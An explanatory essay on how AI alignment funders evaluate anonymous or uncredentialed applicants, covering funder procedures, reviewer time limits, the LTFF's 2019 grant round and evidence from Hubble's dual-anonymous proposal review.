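# How alignment grantmakers should evaluate anonymous or uncredentialed researchers

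## How alignment funders choose, and who applies without credentials

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. A small group of philanthropic funders pays for much of the work done outside AI companies, and governments have begun to fund it too. Some applicants have no degree, institutional post, publications or recognisable name. A grantmaker, the person who investigates a proposal and recommends for or against it, has to judge both the idea and the applicant. Hiding the applicant's identity could keep prestige from swaying that judgement, but it could also remove evidence the grantmaker needs.

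### Why alignment proposals are hard to judge

Researchers do not agree on which methods will work. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, then still called Open Philanthropy, invited applications in 21 areas of technical research. Its staff admitted in the *Request for Proposals* that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators already knew, and that they were far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on systems much more capable than people. They set a high bar for three topics, among them conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new ways of aligning superintelligent systems. An outsider with a theory would probably apply under those headings, so although the funder welcomed newcomers, it held the proposals they were most likely to submit to its strictest standard.

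Results also come late, because much of the research concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can run the final test until someone builds them. Funders of early-stage work also expect most of their grants to disappoint. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes a portfolio in which most grants return little or nothing and an occasional large success makes up for the rest. If nine out of ten projects fail, a funder with that strategy has learned very little about whether it chose badly.

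A venture capitalist can usually lose no more than the money invested, but an alignment grant can also do harm. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a small philanthropic fund, worries about grants that speed up AI progress or give a dangerous system an undeserved reputation for safety. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a scoring scale from -5 to +5, which lets reviewers mark a proposal as net harmful.

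### The funders and their procedures

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, a field that takes in policy work as well as alignment research. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

Coefficient's 2025 call, now closed, began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent a research plan and a budget. For small grants, the only further step was likely to be a short video call. Coefficient expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million. 80,000 Hours says AI safety grantmakers generally rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Grantmakers also consult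 people who have worked closely with the applicant, since applicants have a strong incentive to present themselves favorably.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a more elaborate process, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million of the investor Jaan Tallinn's money across its 2026 rounds. An applicant first needs a "speculation grant", an early award approved by one of a group of trusted individuals. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. A panel of recommenders, six in the main track, then skims every eligible application and evaluates some in depth. SFF will not fund an individual without a fiscal sponsor, so an unaffiliated researcher has to find an organisation with charity status to host the project before applying.

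In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform that uses the same method but drops the speculation grant and the sponsor requirement. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can also list projects, or they can list evaluators they trust and have those evaluators' rankings direct their money. When two parties want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Habryka expected the first round to move $15 million to $25 million. Staff give each application ratings of one to five stars before evaluators see it, and it also carries a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text.

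For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the natural place for an unknown individual to apply, since it took applications at any time and required no introduction. From 2017 onwards, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it, as its outgoing lead explained in *Closing the LTFF*. The old managers direct up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also takes open applications and typically makes grants below $150,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* puts the seed money at about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient planned to spend that year.

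Some LTFF managers also make grants through the ARM Fund. There, one principal investigator writes an assessment and scores the proposal, and the other managers may add scores. The fund approves a grant if the average clears a threshold, which it expected to set between 2.5 and 3. A proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would be funded if the threshold were 2.5 but not if it were 3.

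Manifund, a funding platform, does much of its work in public. Its essay *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* urges other funders to publish grant amounts and have applicants publish their proposals. Manifund also gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement, a practice called regranting.

The largest public programme for funding alignment research is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI and its partners have assembled £27 million for it. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

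### What funders want to know about the applicant

Evidence about an applicant includes credentials, a track record and references, and someone may have some of these without the others. A credential is a formal mark of standing, such as a doctorate, a post or a university affiliation. A track record is the work someone has already done, whether or not an institution vouches for it, such as published experiments that others have replicated. A reference is a judgement of the applicant by someone the funder trusts, such as a former collaborator who says the applicant finishes projects.

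The ARM Fund lists track record among its criteria and does not mention degrees. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, lists questions for an assessor, with separate ones about the applicant's competence and how strongly past colleagues endorse them. References work best where people all know each other. According to the Manifund essay, people in the AI safety community trust each other highly because the community is small and socially interwoven, but the author doubts that this will last as the community grows.

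Masking, also called blinding, means withholding the applicant's identity from the people who judge the work. A grantmaker would read a plan for catching deception in language models without learning whether a professor or a dropout wrote it. Coefficient, SFF, the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons do not include masking in the procedures they have described, and most of them collect information that would defeat it. For example, one of the four required sections of the Lightcone application is headed "Who is involved?" UK AISI's announcement does not mention masking, but its staff assessed team capability from the first sift, which would have been hard to do without knowing something about the team.

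The anonymity in these systems covers the judges. SFF lets the people who approve speculation grants stay anonymous, and Lightcone evaluators may work under a pseudonym. Habryka warns that new funders are less likely to entrust money to a pseudonymous evaluator, because they would struggle to learn about that person elsewhere. Funders have the same difficulty learning about an applicant without a known name.

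### Why reviewers' time limits grants

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent about twenty minutes on the figure and had low confidence in it. With that many staff, granting a billion dollars a year would mean $17 million to $33 million per person.

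In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The LTFF's average grant is about $43,000. Distributing $30 million in grants of that size would take about 700 grants, or nearly three every working day. Time spent on a stranger's $40,000 proposal also leaves less time for a $4 million proposal from an organisation the grantmaker already knows.

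Funders have responded in ways that make it harder for unknown researchers to get grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. FAR.AI, a research organisation with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute, considered only researchers nominated by established experts. In *Grantmaking*, it cited limited evaluation capacity and said it planned public calls later. Coefficient closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time working out what the field lacks and seeking out founders to fill those gaps.

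The need to work quickly also affects how grantmakers read proposals. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that they look for the information that would justify a "no" fastest, so they can concentrate on the strongest proposals. A single call can bring in 500 proposals. After their first round, Lightcone evaluators should expect to work 20 to 30 hours per round. Spread over 1,000 applications, 30 hours would be less than two minutes each, though the platform does not require evaluators to read every application.

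A shortage of staff time may explain only part of this. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and 80,000 Hours wrote its guide to persuade people to take such jobs, so both had a reason to stress the shortage. In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF moves millions after a month or two of work by temporary recruits. He argued that either this is easy and Coefficient could do it too, or SFF is doing damage. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months and that some were waiting in its queue. He also gave reasons unrelated to staff time. Some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient's money, and some could use more of it well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding.

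The LTFF's outgoing lead is even more sceptical, and doubts in *Closing the LTFF* that evaluator hours are the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. The lead would rather see the field get better at noticing important things that others underrate. If the lead is right, hiring more grantmakers would shorten the queue without making anyone better at recognising a good idea from an unknown person. But the arithmetic above still seems to hold for small grants to unknown people, whatever is true of the five organisations on Alexander's list.

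### The argument over formal scoring

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety funders choose by intuition because they have no formal scoring criteria. Several of these funders had turned the group down and it had run out of money, so its head had a grievance against them. The critic's proposed model was public funding for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Under the proposal, funders could still overrule the total score but would have to explain why in writing. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for its governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically" and its refusal letter contained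 no scores.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) doubted that any functional fund has formalised criteria, and added that the LTFF deliberately brought together people with different principles. Another had come to think that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly have to rely on their best guesses. A grantmaker at another organisation feared that if funders counted meetings with congressional staff, advocates would arrange hundreds of useless ones.

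The claim about functional funds is wrong, since the critic could point to foundations that publish their scoring sheets. The other two objections have more force for alignment research than for housing, where someone can count the apartments at the end of the year. The criticism does establish that outsiders cannot tell how much an applicant's name contributed to a decision. The LTFF scored each proposal on the same scale as the ARM Fund, but a single score of +3 doesn't show how much was for the idea and how much was for the person. Lightcone Commons has not moved towards the critic's position either, as Habryka requires no particular rubric and wants evaluators to build their own methods.

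A shared rubric would probably improve reliability, the degree to which independent reviewers agree about the same proposal. Reliability is low if one manager often gives a plan +4 when another, reading separately, gives it -1. Validity is the degree to which review scores predict how good the work turns out to be. If five managers all gave +4 to plan after plan and every plan failed, their scores would be highly reliable but have no validity. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has learned from seeing what its hundreds of AI grants since 2015 did and did not achieve. That experience is relevant, but it is not a comparison of review scores with outcomes.

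Reviewers may be able to reject hopeless proposals but unable to rank the decent ones. In a partial lottery, which is designed for this situation, reviewers decide which proposals are fundable and the funder picks among those at random. If the Alignment Project had used one, its staff would have shortlisted the same 101 proposals and then drawn 60 of them at random.

### Three applicants who are easy to confuse

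An applicant might have left school at eighteen and spent three years posting alignment experiments, with the code, on a public forum. They would have no credentials but a substantial track record, which a grantmaker could check in an afternoon. In 2019, commenters were already pressing the LTFF on how much such public work should count.

Some applicants have neither credentials nor public work. If a nurse who has read about alignment in the evenings for a year sends in ten pages, the grantmaker has only those pages to judge. The ARM Fund is very open to people with no experience in AI safety, provided that other signals suggest they may do great work. This helps a physicist who wants to change fields more than it helps the nurse, because the physicist's credentials can provide those signals.

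An applicant who hides their legal name could be either of these people, or a tenured professor whose employer would disapprove. A funder can see the track record of a researcher who has used one pseudonym for years, but not that of somebody who invents a name for the application. It also matters whom the applicant is hiding from. The Transformative AI Fund will keep a grant out of its public database when the work needs privacy, but the fund still knows who the recipient is. Coefficient makes its awards conditional on legal due diligence, which an applicant using a made-up name is unlikely to pass.

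Masking would affect these applicants very differently. It would hide the self-taught experimenter's lack of a degree, but also their three years of experiments. For the nurse, it would hide only the lack of a CV. Little would change for the pseudonymous researcher, except that the other applicants would be nameless too.

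## The case for judging the person as well as the proposal

Many alignment grantmakers read a proposal mainly as evidence about the person who wrote it, because they expect the plan to change. Suppose a funder pays a researcher for six months to find out whether a language model's internal activity shows when the model is lying. In the fifth week, the researcher discovers that the method only detects long sentences. The value of the remaining five months now depends on whether the researcher admits this and finds something better to do. Nobody could have predicted that from the proposal. The best evidence is probably what the researcher did the last time a project went wrong, and masking the applicant's identity would hide it.

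Funders let researchers change their plans. In 2019 the LTFF asked only that grantees spend the money on their project "in some fashion" and within legal limits. Applicants to Habryka's platform can rewrite a proposal after submitting it, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* encourages this if their plans change.

Habryka, an LTFF manager in 2019, took the idea furthest when he recommended $50,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation then about twenty years old. Its core staff had worked on alignment when doing so brought neither money nor status, and he saw this as a sign of integrity. He inferred from it that MIRI would often be right even when it did something strange for reasons he couldn't see, an inference he could make only because he knew who was applying.

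The LTFF's managers judged themselves the same way when they closed the fund. They did not give the fund's name to the new team, and the outgoing lead explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

### The April 2019 round

One round of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) shows this reasoning in unusual detail, because the managers explained their choices at length and then argued about them with readers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 from almost 100 applications. Several went to independent alignment researchers, and others went to forecasting platforms, a community centre in Moscow and a maker of explanatory videos. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, paid for 21 of the grants, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019). Private donors paid for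 the other two.

A reader asked why the other applications had failed. Habryka's first reason was that some plans seemed good, but he did not have the time it would take to assess the applicants. He added that this was probably why the team tended to fund people it already knew. Most of his other reasons concerned the proposal. He could not understand the plan, or it had little to do with the fund's purpose, or it was hugely ambitious on a tiny budget. A reviewer who did not know who the applicants were could have rejected those applications too.

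Another commenter objected that a fund should not appoint managers who lack the time to vet strangers. The commenter suggested that if managers really had no time, they could judge proposals blind, on quality alone, or use a more structured and partly anonymous process based on past achievements and answers to set questions.

Habryka replied that most of the plans required considerable skill. If he knew nothing beyond the application, he would need at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, to interview the applicant, collect testimonials and think the case through. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good.

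### How much the vetting would cost

Habryka estimated that vetting 100 applications would take an extra 250 to 500 hours, then suggested halving that because a first screen would probably remove about 50. But at 5 to 10 hours each, 100 applications would take 500 to 1,000 hours, so 250 to 500 is already the total for the 50 that remain. A full-time month is about 165 hours, so vetting those 50 would have occupied one and a half to three people for the month the review lasted. The fund had five managers, all volunteers with other work, and the round had already taken about 80 hours.

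The vetting would not have cost much money. Another commenter worked out that Habryka's estimate of the fund's overheads valued staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, the vetting would have cost between $21,000 and $43,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the money the fund gave out. Habryka's current platform pays evaluators 2% of what they recommend, as he explains in *Lightcone Commons*. His objection in 2019 was that very few people had both a record of good judgement in the field and the freedom to do the work full-time.

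The estimate also assumes that every applicant was a stranger, but Habryka says somebody on the team had at least an indirect connection to most of them. If 15 of the 50 were complete strangers, vetting them would have taken 75 to 150 hours. The estimate is therefore a decent argument against masking, since a fund that hides names can't use the vetting it has already done, but a much weaker argument for turning strangers away.

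Vetting takes more time as the number of applicants grows. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications. If a first screen had removed half, vetting the rest at Habryka's rate would have taken 2,200 to 4,400 hours, or one to two people's full working year. Its managers were mostly giving the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. The successor fund has a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents this mainly as a way to answer applicants faster, but it should also make it easier to spend a day vetting an unknown applicant.

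Habryka offered no data for the claim that unvetted grants would do net harm, and he did not always follow his own rule. He recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety without having had time to look into the positive reviews he had received of Lummis's work. The grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do damage. He also recommended $28,000 to give copies of a novel to mathematics olympiad contestants. He did not know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, and had no strong endorsement of him, but Yagudin was working with groups that had run similar projects, and there was little risk of harm. Habryka seems to have accepted thin vetting when the potential harm was small. That exception would cover many small research grants to unknown people, but not a project that might speed up dangerous AI work.

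### What the managers got from knowing the applicant

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 to spend more time on alignment. Habryka admired how Turner had worked in public on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, and did not treat his doctoral studies as a reason for the grant. Turner had reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks there and asked readers what to study next. He had also started on open problems well before finishing the standard background reading, and posted his ideas early enough for others to criticise them.

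Habryka thought much less of the ideas. Turner was working on impact measures, which define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit its side effects. Habryka considered this very unlikely to produce much progress on the core of the alignment problem, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. But other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about it. He wrote that without their enthusiasm he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.

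If Habryka had seen only a masked research plan, he would presumably have voted against it. His enthusiasm came from the forum posts and didn't depend on Turner's legal name, so a researcher posting under a persistent pseudonym could have built the same record. The endorsements are harder to separate from the person, but the researchers who gave them were praising public work, so a funder could have asked them about a pseudonymous author.

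For the $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman for independent research, by contrast, Habryka relied on his own impression of Flexman, other people's impressions, and a strong recommendation from a researcher who wanted to hire Flexman. A stranger with the same ability could not have supplied any of these. Habryka disclosed that he and Flexman lived in the same house, and admitted that he had not seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgement and competence.

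Anand Srinivasan, who had dropped out of MIT, received $30,000 to develop a way of proving what particular AI systems can and cannot represent. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, had founded a software company with him. Zhu found the research directions promising and wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety every time they talked. Srinivasan's lack of credentials did not matter in this case because Zhu could judge him from their years of working together. MIRI researchers were also to assess the work later, which is some safeguard.

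When Habryka recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, he wrote that the small amount of her research he had read looked promising but was not the reason for the grant. He wanted to give someone already in the community time to find the right job. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. On that view, time spent in the community works much like a degree. It may well be evidence about a researcher, but it takes years to get and is easier to get in some cities than in others.

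### Whether the applicant suits the project

Linch Zhang, who later joined the LTFF as a part-time manager, thought that more than half of applications might be rejected immediately because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. Among projects that the managers considered seriously, Zhang wrote, most rejections had to do with the applicant. The managers doubted the person's general competence or skills for the project, or had vetted the person badly.

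The same proposal can be stronger or weaker depending on who would carry it out, which is a good argument against judging the text alone. A ten-page plan to test whether language models hide their abilities might be excellent coming from someone who has built three such tests, and hopeless coming from someone who has never trained a model. The difference is the three earlier tests, and a reviewer could examine their code and results without learning the builder's name, provided that somebody confirmed whose work it was.

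Zhang's third cause is awkward for the fund because a rejected applicant can't tell whether the managers found a poor fit or failed to look properly. Zhang also advised grantmakers not to spend long on any one application, since further investigation seldom changes the decision. That is sensible for the average application, but it works against strangers if Habryka is right that evaluating them takes 5 to 10 hours longer. A manager who has worked with an applicant has already spent those hours before the application arrives.

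Asya Bergal, who became the LTFF's chair in 2021, would reject applicants with no track record in the area and no reference she trusted if their project was worthwhile only when done exceptionally well. She set a lower bar for people who wanted to find out whether they were suited to alignment research. When a physicist with a doctorate asked her whether newcomers needed a record in AI safety, she said they did not. She thought some of the fund's most valuable grants paid for capable people to move in from other fields. If one of them turned out to be good, the fund had in some sense paid for a lifetime of research.

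The costs support her argument. At the LTFF's average of about $43,000 a grant, twenty such trials would cost $860,000. That would be cheap if one person did good work for thirty years, even if the other nineteen went back to their old jobs. The plan hardly matters in such a grant, since the grant mainly provides information about the person.

But Bergal still had to choose among newcomers. She considered their academic credentials and references, whether their earlier work was impressive by the standards of their own field, whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic, and how they came across in conversation. So credentials count most for newcomers, for whom the bar is lowest, which again favours the physicist over the self-taught nurse. A funder could replace some of the missing evidence by setting applicants a task.

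### Whether weak grants damage a young field

If a grant is a bet on a person, a funder could fund anyone above a certain level of talent, whatever they propose. One commenter urged Bergal to do roughly that. She refused, even though the LTFF sometimes backed a project it found unexciting for the sake of the applicant's career. She argued that much of a grant's effect is on the field around it, and that weak work dilutes a young field, attracts more weak work, and drives away able people because the field seems amateurish to them. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which Muehlhauser had studied as a field that failed to grow.

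The commenter thought people would forget most weak work, and worried more that funders would try to guess what other people will respect and end up filtering out contrarians. The commenter pointed to a list of 34 cases in which peer reviewers had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. Bergal answered that the LTFF had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave a lot of weight to a single manager's strong enthusiasm. Many of its grants had fallen below at least one manager's bar.

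Neither of them had evidence from alignment itself. Cryonics is a poor comparison because scientists have other reasons to doubt it, including that nobody has revived a frozen person. Bergal herself doubted that most weak grants could cripple a field this way. The worry was also more reasonable when the field was smaller. The LTFF gave away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020, so a few bad projects could make up a visible share of what a newcomer saw. They would make up a far smaller share today.

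Even if Bergal was right, her argument calls for high standards, which a reviewer can apply without knowing who did the work. Habryka had the same fear about Turner's grant, that it would spread what he saw as dubious philosophical assumptions, and he would have had it whoever had written the proposal. One version of the argument does require knowing who the applicant is. The ARM Fund wants to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or make the field hostile to open inquiry, and a well-written plan will not reveal either risk. A funder could still check for these risks after judging the proposals.

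### What only the grantmakers' network can supply

Some things about a researcher are known only to people who have worked with them. In 2023 four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,200 to a project led by Jesse Hoogland, which studied how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. The largest contributor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because donors could recognize Hubinger's expertise but lacked his knowledge of Hoogland. The reviewer in Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* felt unable to judge whether the research would succeed, and relied on the endorsements of respected researchers and the quality of the team.

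The bet seems to have paid off. *Regranting in 2026* suggests that the grant to Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of the project, could be the best AI safety grant of 2023, judged by later funding. That is weak evidence, since later funders may have listened to the same endorsers, and the example comes from a list of successes. But a mentor who has watched someone work for months plausibly knows more about them than any form could reveal. A masked process can't use that knowledge, and applicants whom no mentor has met can't benefit from it.

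Habryka denied that people needed to know a grantmaker personally to get a grant. He had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote about, and the fund had chosen managers whose social circles did not overlap. He gave some weight to a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom he had exchanged emails only once, because Cowen had shown good judgement in public. He limited that weight because he did not know how readily Cowen gave referrals. He also counted good judgement in forum discussions, the only one of these routes open to a pseudonymous stranger. He said that without any such connection, it was often very hard to judge an applicant's competence. A later manager of the fund left and became sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

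Grant outcomes give some support to relying on past work. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for the results of 23 grants from the April 2019 round and the one before it. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had gone worse, and six had too little information available to judge. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. A reader of the full, unpublished evaluation drew the same conclusion about people who had provided value before, and distinguished them from people who merely seemed prestigious.

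Sempere made quick judgements and could see the names, and people who already publish a lot are easier to find online. The exercise also had no rejected applicants for comparison, so it can't show whether the managers chose well. Sempere thought the pattern suggested a system in which people prove themselves by working for free and get paid later, and warned that such a system has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people with savings. A nurse who can't afford six months without pay, for example, will find it hard to build the track record needed for a grant.

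## The case for hiding who applied

People who favour masking can accept that a researcher's history matters, but they think a grantmaker should judge the idea first and learn the name late or never. A grantmaker who sees a familiar name at the top of a proposal has an opinion before reading the plan, and experiments with famous and unknown authors suggest that this opinion affects the reading.

### How names take over the discussion

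The best-documented example comes from the panels that allocate observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) brings in outside astronomers to rank the proposals, of which only about one in five succeeds. In 2017 two consultants, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, sat in on the panels. About 60% of the conversations they observed touched on the proposing team's qualifications, earlier work or citation rates, according to STScI's then director, Sembach (2021), in *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews*.

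STScI began hiding applicants' names in 2018. *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) describes the first round. One reviewer wondered aloud who a team was, to work out whether it had access to other telescopes. The panel soon realised that it needed to know what supporting data the team would use, which the proposal should have explained. Natarajan, who chaired the panels, found the discussions deeper than before. Neither she nor Strolger, who had led the design of the new system, was a neutral witness, but Johnson and Kirk also heard no talk about the proposers when they returned the following year.

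An alignment grantmaker hunting for a quick "no" has even more reason to fall back on names.

### Complaints about personal connections

Many alignment funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members have long complained that its funding follows personal connections. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 forum post, described a start-up that pressed a funder to explain a rejection and was told that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied more on "the strength and quality of references". Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer. The writer posted anonymously to avoid jeopardising projects that might need money from the funders the post criticised.

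In the comments, a manager of the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, wrote that the fund had found all its earlier grantees through the managers' personal network. When it invited applications for the first time, it funded about a quarter of them. The network had probably been missing fundable projects, although the managers may have already known some of the successful applicants. The manager instead pointed out that few people had applied, that about half the applications were clearly too weak, and that the managers could have vetted more. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy added that new grants were taking more effort, sometimes because staff did not know the people involved.

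Masking would remove the advantage of applicants the reviewers know, at least while reviewers are reading the plan. It can't help people whom a nomination-only funder never considers. It also works only if the reviewers understand the research. It would not have helped the first start-up, because a funder that can't judge the idea and can't see the references has no basis for a decision.

### Presumptive blinding

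In *No Peeking* (2024), which is mainly about journals, Ballantyne and Celniker put the burden of proof on whoever wants reviewers to see an author's name. Under their norm of presumptive blinding, a journal should withhold "task-irrelevant" information, meaning information that is not good evidence for answering the reviewer's question, unless withholding it has a significant downside. They think even well-meaning reviewers can't be relied on to ignore an irrelevant fact once they have seen it.

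Ballantyne and Celniker argue that reviewers should treat a track record as task-irrelevant. They accept in principle that past work can predict future work. If 95% of an author's earlier papers were good, and a reviewer was less reliable than that at telling good papers from bad, the reviewer would do better to trust the record. But they deny that real reviewers can know when they are in that position. The new project may involve different methods or a different team, some researchers lower their standards after winning tenure, and the published record leaves out the projects that failed.

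That conclusion seems too strong for grants. A journal reviewer has the finished paper, while a grantmaker has a plan and must predict whether the applicant will carry it out. A former colleague may know about an applicant's unpublished failures, which is a reason to ask for references rather than ignore the past. Reviewers also don't know how reliably they judge plans.

Ballantyne and Celniker point out that a fact can be irrelevant at one stage of review and relevant later. An applicant's doctorate is some evidence about whether they could run a proposed experiment, but none about whether the experiment would detect deception in a language model. A grantmaker could therefore judge the experiment without seeing the CV, then use the CV to judge whether the applicant could run it, a procedure known as sequential unmasking. Ballantyne and Celniker also argue that even a small field, where reviewers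 often recognise each other's work, should mask names, because the field may grow and newcomers need a way in.

### How Hubble's review works

STScI calls its system dual-anonymous review, meaning that reviewers and applicants don't know each other's identities. An astronomer writes two documents. The main one, the scientific case, contains no names, affiliations, acknowledgements or sources of funding. Applicants cite their own papers in the third person, so "as we have shown" becomes "as Doe et al. showed". They describe unpublished results as private communications and may not discuss the team, even anonymously.

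The second document is a short statement of the team's expertise. Applicants must also supply their names, but STScI withholds both from reviewers. It can disqualify a proposal that breaks the rules, but rarely does. In 2025, it disqualified five of 833 submissions for breaching anonymity, according to its *HST Cycle 33* (2025).

Reviewers first grade the proposals separately, and panels then discuss and rank the stronger ones. For the smallest requests, STScI now uses the separate grades alone. Jones (2026), briefing reviewers in *HST Cycle 34*, tells them to assume the team can do the work, to call the proposal "it" rather than "they", and not to guess who wrote it. An STScI scientist attends each panel and can stop the conversation if it turns to the team. Because STScI knows the names, it can identify most conflicts of interest itself. A reviewer with a conflict leaves the room without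 giving the reason.

The panel opens the expertise statements only after fixing the ranking, and only for proposals it is about to recommend. Reviewers get about 20 minutes to read them and can't move any proposal up. If a team is clearly unqualified, they can recommend rejecting its proposal, with detailed reasons, and the STScI director makes the final decision. The next proposal in the ranking does not take the rejected one's place, so a reviewer can't use this stage to help a favourite. Jones reports that no panel has removed a proposal this way in eight years.

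NASA told its other astrophysics observing programmes to adopt dual-anonymous review from 2020, and it also hides applicants' identities for some research grants. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would use dual-anonymous review for studies preparing for a possible future telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory (NASA, 2026).

### What happened to women and first-time applicants

STScI began hiding applicants' names because proposals led by women succeeded less often than those led by men. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, examined the rounds from 2001 onwards and found that men had the higher success rate in every one. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, though it could explain the gap in any single round.

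STScI tried partial measures first. It took the lead investigator's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed the team alphabetically without identifying the leader. Sembach reports that none of these changes had a significant effect on the outcome. In the last two of these rounds, the grades reviewers gave on their own showed no systematic difference between men and women, but men still did better in the final results. That fits the argument that discussing the team introduces the bias.

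In 2018, the first Hubble round with no names at all, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men. Orzel's *Thoughts on Gender-Blind Reviews in Astronomy* counts only 12 successful proposals led by women and 28 led by men. Women had led 138 proposals, so with one fewer success their rate would also have been 8.0%. The gap had been unusually wide the year before, at 13% for women and 24% for men according to Scientific American's *Hubble Telescope Test Inspires Changes at NASA to Combat Gender Bias*, so it would probably have narrowed anyway.

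In Sembach's longer and more informative comparison, the average gap fell from 5 percentage points in the rounds before full masking to 1 point in the first three rounds after it. But men again had higher success rates from 2019 to 2021, as *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of proposals for the European X-ray telescope XMM-Newton, notes. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, found a statistically significant improvement for women. But they counted the half measures as masking, so reviewers could still see surnames in four of their five "masked" rounds.

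The change for newcomers was much larger. In the seven rounds before full masking, people leading a Hubble project for the first time accounted for about 6% of accepted proposals, and never more than 13%. Their share rose to 15% in 2018, 28% in 2019 and 33% in 2020, and was still 30% in 2025.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that masking caused any of this, because other things changed too. The 2018 round ran four months later than usual and covered only medium and large observing proposals and large archive projects, according to Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*. From 2020, STScI stopped discussing the smallest requests in panels. The newcomer figures also cover only winners, not everyone who applied. If masking encouraged more newcomers to apply, their share of winners could have risen even if reviewers judged as before. That would still be a benefit, but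 it wouldn't show that reviewers had been unfair. To isolate the effect on reviewers, STScI would have had to send the same proposals to masked and unmasked panels in the same round.

Evidence from other telescopes supports masking less. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process after Cycle 8* (2022) reports that when ALMA, a large radio observatory, hid its applicants' names, first-time investigators still got the worst rankings and the results by gender did not change significantly. ALMA had also replaced most of its panels with a system in which applicants review each other's proposals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking either. XMM-Newton does not hide names, yet its results for men and women resemble Hubble's after masking.

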